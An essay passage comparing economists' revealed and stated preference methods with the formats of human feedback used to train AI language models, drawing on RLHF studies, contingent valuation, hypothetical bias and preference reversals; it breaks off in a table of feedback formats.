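# Revealed and stated preference in choosing human feedback formats for AI

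## Revealed preference, stated preference and the forms of human feedback

Human feedback is evidence that people give an AI system about what they want from it. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, on tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good result. Choosing among the several formats of feedback raises a question that economists have disputed since the 1930s, whether people's choices or their statements are better evidence of what they want. Observers infer a revealed preference from a choice that has consequences for the chooser, and a stated preference from what a person says, scores or picks when the answer doesn't affect their own life.

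Suppose a tenant receives a four-page letter from her landlord about building works and asks an assistant to summarise it in two sentences. The summary gives the reason for the works and how long they will probably take, but omits the deadline for objections, which is what she most needs to know.

Suppose a user asks an AI for a two-sentence summary to send to her flatmate, and wants to improve the result. She could write the summary herself, which is a demonstration, an example of the wanted behaviour that the person produces. She could ask for a second summary and say which of the two is better, which is a comparison. She could give a rating, which is a score or a thumb for one output, such as 3 out of 7 or a thumbs down. She could write "you left out the deadline, and the first sentence adds nothing", which is a critique, a written or marked account of what is good or bad in an output.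 Or she could add the deadline, delete the first sentence and forward the summary without commenting on it. Her edit is implicit feedback, which is evidence from ordinary use, such as accepting, editing, clicking or returning.

The tenant has the same wish in all five cases, but a developer would learn something different from each form of feedback. The 3 out of 7 shows that something is wrong, but not what. The comparison helps only if just one of the two summaries mentions the deadline. The critique identifies the fault. The demonstration includes the deadline, but also many features of the tenant's prose style that she may not care about. The edit shows what she bothered to fix. If she had given up and read the letter instead, the developer would have seen only that she closed the window.

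### Choices and statements in economics

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. Its main principle, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (2019), is that a consumer who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, Samuelson's test of consistency, if they reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

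Suppose a shopper buys only bread and apples. In week one, a loaf costs $1 and a bag of apples costs $2. She buys basket X, two loaves and four bags, for $10. She could have afforded basket Y, four loaves and two bags, which cost $8. In week two the prices swap, and she buys Y for $10 although X would have cost $8. Her first choice implies that she prefers X to Y and her second implies the reverse, so no fixed ranking of the two baskets fits both purchases. If she had instead bought Y in week one and X in week two, spending $8 each time, her choices would not conflict, because the other basket cost $10 each week, more than she spent.

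Later economists extended the test to longer records. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out when a utility function, which gives each option a number, higher for better ones, can explain a finite set of purchases. The observer doesn't have to question the shopper, but must know the choice set (the options she was choosing from) and assume that her tastes stay the same between observations. If she never noticed the bread shelf in week one, or had guests in week two, the contradiction in her purchases doesn't show that her preferences are confused.

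Researchers can instead ask people what they prefer. *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) traces this method to the psychologist Leon Thurstone, who in 1931 proposed asking people how many pairs of shoes, combined with six hats, they would find as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. Economists in the audience doubted that such answers could predict what people buy, and for about forty years the profession did not use them systematically to study demand.

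Two kinds of survey question are now common. In a willingness-to-pay survey, respondents state a sum, such as how much their household would pay to protect a woodland. In a choice experiment, they choose from a menu of options. Ben-Akiva and colleagues give the example of paper towels that differ in price, number of sheets, absorbency, wet strength and brand. The respondent chooses a product from each of a series of menus but buys nothing. Louviere, Flynn and Carson distinguish stated-preference data, which come from surveys, from revealed-preference data, which come from behaviour in real markets. A choice experiment therefore counts as stated preference, even though the respondent makes choices.

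Official practice still favours revealed data. In the UK government's appraisal manual, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the examples of revealed preference are the extra that buyers pay for houses near green space, and the time and money that visitors spend to reach a site with free entry. The example of stated preference is the health department's surveys of how people value different health outcomes. The manual says officials should use stated preference only where robust revealed data are lacking, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. A particular worry is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay or choose and what they do when the choice is real.

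The case for using surveys anyway is largely practical. A survey can ask about a product that does not exist yet, for which there is no purchase data, and it lets the researcher choose which options people compare. AI developers often lack data on users' choices too, since they want judgements on the outputs of a model that no user has tried.

### From feedback to a trained model

To train an assistant from human feedback, developers usually collect judgements, fit a model that predicts them, and then train the assistant to score well under that model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this procedure at OpenAI to a task much like the tenant's, which was to write good summaries of Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Annotators marked which of two summaries of a post was better. Annotators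 are paid to give feedback, usually on outputs they did not ask for. The researchers released 64,832 of these comparisons.

The next step was to fit a reward model, a network that reads a post and a summary and returns a single number, its prediction of how good people would find the summary. The formula that connects such numbers to people's picks is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. Economists know it as the logit model. If A has utility u(A) and B has utility u(B), the probability that a person picks A is

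P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very high β the person almost never makes a mistake. With β = 1 and a utility gap of 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises that to 88%.

The formula depends only on the product of β and the gap, so a careful judge of two similar summaries and a careless judge of two very different ones can produce the same 73%. A developer cannot tell from the comparisons alone which of these happened. Stiennon and colleagues in effect set β to 1, so the difference is included in the scale of the reward model's scores. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability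 the reward model gave the annotator's pick, which is 0.31 for a probability of 73% and 1.31 for 27%.

The formula also assumes Luce's axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If people pick A over B at odds of 2.7 to 1, and B over C at the same odds, the axiom implies that they pick A over C at odds of 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) identifies places where the axiom fails in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models. A reward model fitted in this way is therefore a convenient simplification of how people choose.

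In the last step, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its summaries get higher scores from the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the language model drifted far from its starting point, partly to keep it from producing text unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

Demonstrations come earlier in the process. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to help make InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions. The contractors wrote the kind of answers the model should give, and the researchers trained a model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model). The contractors also ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train the reward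 model.

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise picks and treats ratings as secondary. Separate methods exist for learning from a single thumb up or down and from written critiques. Discussing the alternatives to pairwise picks as a group, Lambert says that they can give a richer signal but are harder to collect, and that developers do not often use them extensively.

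### Which feedback reveals and which states

Whether feedback reveals a preference or states one depends on its format, who gives it and why. Three questions are enough to classify most cases: whether the person makes a choice or a statement, whether the result affects her, and whether she judges on her own behalf or someone else's.

| Feedback | Choice or statement? | Lives with the result? | Judges for whom? |
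|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's comparison | Choice | No | Someone else |
| Annotator's rating or critique | Statement | No | Someone else |
| Annotator's demonstration | Choice among all the answers the annotator could write | No | Someone else, often imagined |
| User's pick between two answers | Choice | Partly | Herself |
| User's thumb up or down | Statement | With the answer, yes; the thumb changes little | Herself |
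| User's critique, typed to the assistant | Statement | Yes, if the assistant revises | Herself |
| User's edit, acceptance or return | Choice | Yes | Herself |

An annotator's comparison of summaries is closest to what economists call a stated-choice experiment. It looks like a revealed preference because the annotator chooses, but the annotator will never use the summary, just as a survey respondent who picks a roll of paper towels takes nothing home. Ouyang and colleagues likewise write that their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences" of a specific group of people, mostly their annotators and themselves.

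Annotators are in one respect further from revealed preference than survey respondents, who at least answer for themselves. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired annotators because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. They paid by the hour, not by the comparison. They kept the recruits who passed a threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and fired the weakest performers as the project went on. Annotators hired on these terms could lose their jobs, and the way to keep them was to predict what the researchers would pick. On one subset of the data, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the annotators had learned the researchers' standard, but much weaker evidence of what the annotators,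 or the readers of Reddit, would want for themselves.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take the comparison with surveys further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure above.) Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that some people answer questions on which they have no opinion, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators do this too, especially on value-laden questions such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. They allow that picking between two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task than answering an abstract survey question, and that a stable preference probably lies behind many picks where one output is clearly better. For example, an annotator who sees two summaries of the landlord's letter, one with the deadline and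 one without, will probably choose as the tenant would. Annotators are more likely to misjudge when they have no stake in the outcome, but many judgements are easy enough to get right anyway.

Demonstrations are harder to classify as stated or revealed preference. Writing an answer takes more effort than clicking on one, and it requires at least some thought about what a good answer contains. But a person can make that effort without having to live with the result. To start the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to invent prompts, some based on uses that people had described when applying to join a waiting list for OpenAI's service. Anyone who answered these invented prompts was writing for an imagined user. Other prompts came from real customers, and the annotator had to guess what the customer wanted. The tenant who rewrites her summary because she is about to send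 it doesn't have to guess what someone else wanted from it.

Feedback from users comes closest to revealed preference. The tenant makes her edit for herself and lives with what she sends. A user's pick between two answers is a more doubtful case. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers side by side and asked which is better. The user asked the question and, unlike an annotator, presumably needs an answer. But she can read both answers whichever she clicks, so a careless click has almost no consequences for her.

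Thumbs are also harder to interpret because users choose when to give them. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an optional thumb tends to signal a very positive or very negative reaction, so a developer should not read it like a score that every user had to give. Drawing on a survey of 141 papers, they classify feedback along nine dimensions, including whether it evaluates, instructs or describes, whether the person volunteers it or responds to a query, and whether it concerns something she observed or something hypothetical. They apply "implicit" not only to ordinary use but also to gestures and spoken remarks that a system must interpret. The nine dimensions do not include whether the person lives with the result, which matters most to an economist.

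Statements can have consequences too. If the tenant types her critique to the assistant and gets a better summary back, she has a good reason to be clear. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this kind of case. Subjects chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between new lotteries on their behalf. One decision, drawn at random from the subjects' own later choices or those of their AI agents, determined a cash bonus. Ellis and Huang call the choices revealed preferences and the instructions stated ones, though the instructions are not stated preferences in the sense of answers on which nothing depends. Because money depended on both, the experiment compares choosing with stating more cleanly than most, but it doesn't test what happens when nothing is at stake.

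### Other meanings of "revealed"

Other authors use "revealed" more loosely. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compare "stated and revealed preferences" in PRISM, a public dataset. In PRISM, 1,396 crowdworkers scored how important attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them in an AI model. They then held conversations with models and rated 29,347 responses on a scale of 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues treat the importance scores as stated preferences and the ratings as revealed ones. The participants were judging answers to their own messages, but giving a score of 40 when they felt 80 would have had no consequences for them. On a strict definition, both sets of scores are therefore stated preferences. The study still makes a useful comparison between people's opinions about answers in general and their opinions about a specific answer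 on the screen.

Even Ellis and Huang, whose own usage is strict about choices, describe two earlier studies as having collected stated and revealed preferences without incentives. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the terms to a language model instead of people. The model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are its decisions in concrete scenarios. A reader of AI research therefore has to check who chose, and what they had at stake, before comparing results.

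### Informativeness, cost and systematic distortion

A developer choosing a feedback format needs to know three things about it. The first is informativeness, or how far an answer narrows down what the person wants. Theorists measure this as information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, in bits. A fully reliable answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds provides one bit. Suppose a developer thinks summary A's utility is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower than summary B's. A judge with β = 1 picks the better summary 73% of the time, so the pick provides only about 0.16 bits. Experimenters more often measure predictive accuracy. Ellis and Huang, for example, give an AI agent either a subject's choices or the subject's instructions, and count how many of the subject's later choices it predicts correctly.

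Feedback takes the time and effort of the person who gives it as well as the developer's money, and developers have to weigh these against how informative the feedback is. In the summarisation project, where several annotators had judged the same pair, one annotator's pick matched the researchers' pick 72% of the time, and the most common pick among three annotators matched it 77% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one judgement per pair to cover more pairs.

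Systematic distortion is error that leans in one direction. Random error tends to average out as answers accumulate, but systematic distortion remains, and a reward model will learn it as though it were part of what people want. Length is a commonly suspected source. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons learned to write longer summaries, and when the researchers controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred those summaries to human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points. That drop may not all reflect distortion, because longer summaries also cover more, and some readers will want the coverage.

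The format of feedback can distort it. In a preference reversal, a person prefers A when choosing but values B more highly when scoring or pricing, so a developer who collected comparisons and one who collected ratings could train their models towards different outputs. Unreliable annotators can also distort feedback. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction, so collecting more answers from the same annotators would not have removed the bias.

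## What economists found when they compared statements with choices

For decades, economists have compared what people say they would pay with what they actually pay, partly because large sums have depended on the results. Their best-known dispute over this began with an oil spill.

### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska. It released over 250,000 barrels of crude oil and fouled 1,300 miles of shoreline, according to *From Exxon to BP* (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao, 2012). Fishermen could work out their losses from the price of fish. Few people visited the area, and one estimate put the value of the lost recreation at only about $4 million. But many people who would never go to Alaska still cared about the damage. Economists call the value these people placed on the area passive-use value. They can't infer it from choices because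 it doesn't affect what people buy or where they travel.

The state of Alaska paid Richard Carson and colleagues to measure this value by contingent valuation, a kind of willingness-to-pay survey that asks people what they would do if a certain programme were offered. Interviewers described a plan to escort tankers through the sound and prevent another such spill, told each respondent what it would cost her household in tax, and asked how she would vote. Different respondents heard different prices. The researchers used the share of yes votes at each price to estimate that the median household would pay about $31, or $2.8 billion across roughly 90 million households.

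Carson (2012) recalls in *Contingent Valuation* that Exxon settled for about $3 billion after seeing the results, including $1 billion for damage to natural resources. Several legal questions were unresolved at the time, so it is hard to know how much the survey influenced the settlement. Exxon had meanwhile taken the unusual step of paying economists to look for flaws in the method itself, rather than simply producing a lower estimate of its own (Banzhaf, 2016, *Constructing markets*). Whitehead, an economist who defends contingent valuation, says the same thing happened after BP's Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. Much of the research on both sides therefore came from people working for a party to a lawsuit. This is a reason to look closely at how each study was designed, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

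### The panel's conditions

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write the rules for future spills, so it asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the method was reliable. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) reviewed the few studies that had compared surveys with real payments. A survey about strawberries overestimated how many people would buy at each price, sometimes by as much as 50%. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers, and asked another group for an actual donation. More people agreed to give when the gift was hypothetical, but among those who agreed, the amounts were similar in both groups.

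The panel concluded that a good survey could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". Its conditions were strict:

- Interviewers should question a random sample of people, preferably face to face.
- Respondents should vote yes or no on a fixed tax instead of naming a sum. People rarely have to put a price on a public good, and naming a huge one is a free way to make a point.
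- Interviewers should remind respondents of other things they could spend the money on, and of similar places that the oil had not reached.
- Respondents should be free not to vote, and those who do vote should explain why.
- Where a design decision is doubtful, researchers should take the option that gives the lower estimate.

The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would treat a survey as unreliable if, for example, the answers did not vary enough with the size of the damage.

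Arrow and colleagues also reported an observation from market research that surveys estimate relative demand better than absolute demand. They suggested that the government value a few standard oil spills with great care. Later surveys could then ask whether people would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent one of the standard ones. The same reasoning favours asking annotators for comparisons rather than ratings.

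### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the study that did most to discredit contingent valuation, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people in a shopping mall what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds were at risk, a second 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average answer by a tenth, so the implied value of one bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

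Economists call this insensitivity to scope. Critics took it to mean that respondents were expressing approval of a good cause, or buying the "warm glow" of giving, rather than valuing the birds. People would pay about the same for that feeling however many birds were involved. If so, the $80 is good evidence that people care about oiled birds, but almost no evidence of how much they care.

Carson objects that the interviewers had also given the deaths as shares of the bird population, "much less than 1%" for the smallest number and "about 2%" for the largest, and even an ecologist might see little difference between those. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study with 1% and 10% of the population at risk, people offered significantly more for the larger share. Carson had earlier found 30 tests in which separate groups of respondents offered more money for a larger amount of a good. In two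 large face-to-face surveys, one about pollution off Los Angeles and one about an Australian conservation area, respondents offered almost twice as much for the larger programme as for the smaller one.

A scope test is a good way to detect a bad survey, but a survey that passes may still be bad. Nobody knows how much more people ought to pay for the larger programme, so "almost twice as much" could be too little or too much.

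Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, therefore wanted a stricter test, which they called adding-up. Suppose researchers ask one group what they would pay to clean up lake A. They tell a second group that lake A is already clean and paid for, and ask what they would pay to clean up lake B. They ask a third group about both lakes together. The first two answers should add up to the third. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed. Eighteen years later, in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, Hausman (2012) was more pessimistic, arguing that respondents often invent their answers on the spot and that the surveys should have "zero weight in public decision-making".

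Carson replies that students also fail adding-up tests about coffee and pizza, which they buy all the time. This is a fair point, but it helps surveys only by comparison. If people have no stable value for two pizzas, their purchases are also a less reliable guide to their preferences than the theory assumes. *From Hopeless to Curious*, a 2013 response to Hausman, claims only that the debate is still open, as its summary puts it, and that dismissing the survey method is unwarranted.

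### How large hypothetical bias is

Experimenters can measure hypothetical bias by asking one group what they would pay and having another group actually pay. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 28 studies that had used the same method for both groups, which gave 83 ratios of hypothetical to actual value. The median ratio was 1.35, so people who would actually pay $10 typically said they would pay $13.50. The mean was 2.60 because a few studies produced very large ratios. A later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, found that people overstated values by a factor of two.

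The ratios vary too much for a developer to safely correct for this by dividing every answer by a constant, and Arrow and colleagues had already warned that no mechanical correction seemed possible. Some changes to the survey help. Murphy and colleagues found that the bias was smaller when people chose between options than when they gave their values in other ways. Researchers also use "cheap talk", which means telling respondents beforehand that people tend to exaggerate and asking them not to. Another method is to ask respondents how sure they are and count a yes only if the person is nearly certain. This can bring stated sums down to about the level of actual donations, though the researcher has to choose the cutoff for certainty.

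Other evidence suggests that surveys can give lower values than behaviour does. In 1996 Carson and colleagues gathered 616 comparisons between survey values and estimates based on behaviour, such as how far people travel to a fishing site or how much more they pay for a house in cleaner air. The survey value was on average 0.89 times the behavioural estimate, with a median of 0.75. The two sets of estimates were fairly well correlated, at 0.78.

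These findings conflict less than they appear to. In many of the experiments, researchers repeatedly told the hypothetical group that nothing depended on their answers, whereas a good field survey presents a policy that the government might adopt and a tax that people would have to pay. The behavioural figures are also estimates. An economist who values a fishing trip from the cost of the journey has to assume a value for the driver's time, and a wrong assumption will change the ratio as easily as dishonest survey answers would. Carson also warns of publication bias. Published ratios tend to be either close to one or very large, which suggests that economists on each side found it easier to publish results their colleagues expected.

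### When an answer has consequences

In 2007 Carson and Theodore Groves proposed a theory that survey respondents will answer truthfully if they think their answers might affect a result they care about, and if the question has the right form.

Suppose a government asks a woman whether she would pay a $30 tax for tanker escorts. The escorts are worth v dollars to her, and a yes raises the probability that the government goes ahead by a small amount q. Saying yes then changes her expected position by

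q × (v − 30)

If the escorts are worth more than $30 to her, this is positive and she should say yes, and if they are worth less, it is negative and she should say no. The size of q doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. If q is zero, all answers leave her equally well off, and economic theory doesn't predict which one she will give.

The argument holds only if the survey makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the government can make everyone pay, and the answer doesn't affect later offers. When these conditions aren't met, Carson and Groves predict that people will mislead in particular directions. If a charity asks people whether they would donate, they have reason to say yes to encourage the appeal, and then let others give. If a company asks whether they would buy a new product, they have reason to say yes to get it into the shops, and decide later whether to buy it. If the product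 is already on sale, they have reason to sound less keen, in the hope of a lower price. Some of what economists had called hypothetical bias could therefore be strategic answering.

Real ballots provide the best test. In a few American cases, researchers ran a survey worded almost the same as a ballot proposition, and Carson reports that the results came close to the actual votes. The surveys underestimated support when researchers counted "don't know" as a no.

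The formula leaves out the effort of answering. If v is $80 and q is one in a million, an honest yes is worth 50 millionths of a dollar to the respondent, or 0.005 cents. That is enough to make honesty better than lying, but hardly enough to justify reading the 39-page questionnaire that Carson's team used in the Exxon Valdez case. People who answer such a survey carefully probably do so out of interest or civic duty. The theory therefore gives stronger reasons to expect honest answers than carefully considered ones.

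### Preference reversal

Critics of surveys also pointed to the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. Economists had expected the two sums to be close, but Banzhaf reports survey estimates in which people wanted 4 to 16 times as much to give something up as they would pay for it. Similar gaps then appeared in experiments where people traded real mugs and chocolate bars. The form of the question affected the answer even when money was at stake, so the problem was not only that survey answers were hypothetical.

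Psychologists had found a clearer example of this. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Subjects first chose the bet they would rather play. Later they saw each bet by itself and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Many chose the safe bet and then asked a higher price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 subjects did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite pattern, choosing the long shot and asking more for the safe bet, was much less common.

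Suppose a subject chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but asks $4 for the safe bet and $6 for the long shot. If she prices them truthfully, the safe bet is exactly as good to her as $4, and the long shot as $6. She would rather have $6 than $4, so her prices imply that she prefers the long shot, and no single set of utilities fits both her choice and her prices.

David Grether and Charles Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to show that this result didn't matter for economics. They listed possible explanations, including that the subjects had too little at stake, and that people asked to name a selling price exaggerate out of habit, as they would when haggling. They paid one group of subjects a flat fee and paid another group based on one of their decisions, drawn at random.

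To get honest prices from the second group, Grether and Plott drew a random offer for the bet. If the offer was at least as high as the subject's price, she sold the bet and received the offer. If not, she played the bet. Under this rule, overstating her price can only hurt her. If the bet is worth $4 to her and she asks $6, an offer of $5 means she has to play the bet when she would rather have sold it.

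The reversals persisted when real money was at stake. When subjects chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 70% of the time, compared with 56% for subjects on the flat fee.

Later work by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most reversals to people pricing the long shot too high. People asked for a price in dollars tend to start from the $16 prize and don't adjust far enough for the 67% chance of losing. When choosing, they pay more attention to the chances. On the strict definition, both the choices and the prices in Grether and Plott's paid group were revealed preferences, because both had consequences. Raising the stakes may therefore reduce hypothetical bias, but it won't make the preferences measured by two formats match.

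### Seeing options together or alone

Answers can also change when the format stays the same and only the choice set differs. In a 1996 paper on his evaluability hypothesis, Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary and to say what they would pay. Some saw two dictionaries together, and others saw only one of them.

| Dictionary | Average price when seen together | Average price when seen alone |
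|---|---|---|
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |
| 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |

Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. People who see only one dictionary therefore judge it by its cover. People who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries as the other, and that this matters more than the cover.

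Hsee and Jiao Zhang later argued that seeing options together causes the opposite mistake. A buyer who compares two televisions side by side in a shop may pay a lot extra for slightly better picture quality. At home she will watch only the one she bought, and may never notice the difference. Seeing options together is better for spotting a missing feature that people will need, but seeing them alone is closer to how they will live with what they get.

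### The case against relying on choices

Some economists doubt the assumption, used so far, that choices are the right standard for judging statements. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and later papers, Amartya Sen argued that people choose for many reasons besides wanting the thing they choose, including manners, duty and concern for others. In one of his examples, a dinner guest would like an apple but leaves it because it is the last one in the bowl. She would have taken one if there had been two. An observer who recorded only what she took would see her prefer an apple to nothing on one evening and the reverse on another.

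This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn preferences without asking questions. The guest is consistent, but an observer has to know the rule about last apples to see that he is. Sen also objected to defining preference as whatever a person chooses. Under that definition, nobody can choose something against her own interests, so an economist who wants to know whether people are doing well has assumed the answer.

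John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian take up this last point in *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008). They distinguish revealed preferences, which explain what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They name five conditions under which the two are more likely to differ:

- **Passive choice.** People often keep whatever they get by default. When one large American company began to enrol new staff in its pension plan automatically, 86% of them took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change. Employees in both groups were free to join or leave.
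- **Complexity.** People facing a long list of investment funds may put off the decision or use a crude rule.
- **Limited experience.** Someone who buys coffee every day learns which kind she likes. Most people choose a mortgage only a few times.
- **Marketing by third parties.** A seller may persuade people to buy things that do them little good.
- **Choices over time.** People plan to save next month, and when next month comes they spend the money.

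The pension example is the hardest to reconcile with revealed preference. If enrolment reveals a wish to save, then similar people at the same company had very different wishes depending on which form the personnel department used.

Economists who favour choices can fairly reply that these are reasons to model people's errors, not to trust surveys. Survey respondents also face unfamiliar and complicated options, and the order and wording of questions influence their answers much as defaults influence choices. An economist who knows that inertia keeps people on the default can estimate its strength and allow for it. She can also study employees who had to make an active choice, or people with long experience of the decision. Beshears and colleagues recommend all of these methods. They also recommend asking people what they want, but as one of six methods.

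The reply's weak point is that an economist can't correct an error in someone's behaviour without knowing which part is the error. Someone who stays in a pension plan may be happy with it, or may never have opened the letter about it. Enrolment records look the same in both cases, and asking the person is often the easiest way to find out which is true.

### Combining statements and choices

Transport economists have had a practical reason to use both kinds of data. Records of real journeys show what people do when they have to pay, but faster routes usually cost more, so it is hard to separate how much people value time from how much they value money. Surveys can vary time and cost independently and include options that don't exist yet, such as a planned railway line, but respondents don't pay the fare. In 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa showed how to estimate a single set of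 preferences from both sources.

Their method can be written with the choice formula that developers use for reward models. Let Δu be the difference in utility between two journeys. The probability that a traveller picks the first is

Real journeys: 1 / (1 + e^(−β₁Δu))

Survey answers: 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₂Δu + b)))

Both lines use the same utilities, but each source has its own rationality coefficient, so survey answers can be more or less noisy than real choices. The constant b allows for a general tendency in the survey answers, such as saying yes to the new train. The researcher sets β₁ to 1 and estimates β₂ relative to it.

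Suppose that in real journeys each extra minute lowers the score in the exponent by 0.04 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.20. Travellers would then pay 20 cents to save a minute. In the survey, the figures are half as large, at 0.02 and 0.10, so the trade-off is still 20 cents a minute. The survey respondents have the same tastes but answer less reliably, so β₂ is 0.5 and the researcher can pool the data.

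Now suppose the survey figures are 0.02 and 0.04. Respondents appear willing to pay 50 cents to save a minute, and no value of β₂ will reconcile that with 20 cents. This is probably because cost matters less to people when they aren't paying. The researcher can still use the survey to estimate the effect of time, and take the effect of cost from real journeys alone.

A combined model treats noise and distortion separately, which a single β cannot do. But the researcher needs at least some real choices and has to decide which tastes the two sources share. If people also misjudge how long their journeys take in real life, the model will include that mistake.

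### Three predictions for AI feedback

If annotators and users behave like the people in these studies, three things should happen when developers collect feedback on AI outputs.

Stated preferences without stakes will drift from choices with stakes. The drift should be greatest for qualities that burden the user, as price did in the transport example. A long answer takes up the reader's time, which an annotator paid by the hour has less reason to mind than someone reading on a phone between meetings. Ratings may also be insensitive to scope, so that an answer with five false claims scores little worse than an answer with one. Users will probably take more care over feedback that changes what they get next.

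People's scores will conflict with their choices, even when they are careful and have money at stake. Someone rating a single answer will tend to rely on what is easy to judge without a comparison, such as tone or layout. Comparing answers should expose more omissions. The tenant with the letter about building works may give a good score to a summary that leaves out the deadline, because she can't tell from the screen that a deadline exists. The omission is obvious when she sees that summary next to one that includes the deadline.

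Finally, behaviour also reflects habits and mistakes. A user may accept a suggestion because accepting is the default, or keep a false statement because she doesn't know it is false. If a writing assistant started inserting suggestions automatically, so that users had to press a key to remove them, its acceptance rate would probably rise even if the suggestions were no better.

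## What each format can show in theory

Economists could compare surveys with purchases because both gave them a price. A demonstration, a thumbs down and a written complaint have no such common unit. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating every piece of feedback as a choice, even when it looks like a statement. They then work out how probable that choice would be under each preference the person might have. Their examples are about robots, but the same model works for a writing assistant.

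### Every format as a choice

The model needs a reward function r, which is a utility function over the assistant's possible behaviours, and a choice set C, which here includes everything the person could have done. A reward function can score a summary but not a thumb or a sentence of complaint, so a grounding function ψ translates each option into behaviour. The probability that the person picks option c is then

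P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and the sum Σ runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option could stand for several behaviours, Jeon and colleagues use the average reward of those behaviours. For a choice between two summaries, the equation is the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models.

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. If an observer knows only how far a person's picks fall short of the best option on average, the formula gives the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the one that assumes nothing more about her. The larger the shortfall, the smaller β is.

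The formats differ in their choice sets and in what the options stand for. In this table, o is the assistant's output.

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: A over B | A and B | Itself | exp(βr(A)) / [exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))] |
| Demonstration d | Every output the person could have produced | Itself | exp(βr(d)) / Σ exp(βr(x)), over all outputs x |
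| Correction k | Every change the person could have made | The output with that change, o + k | exp(βr(o + k)) / Σ exp(βr(o + k′)), over all changes k′ |
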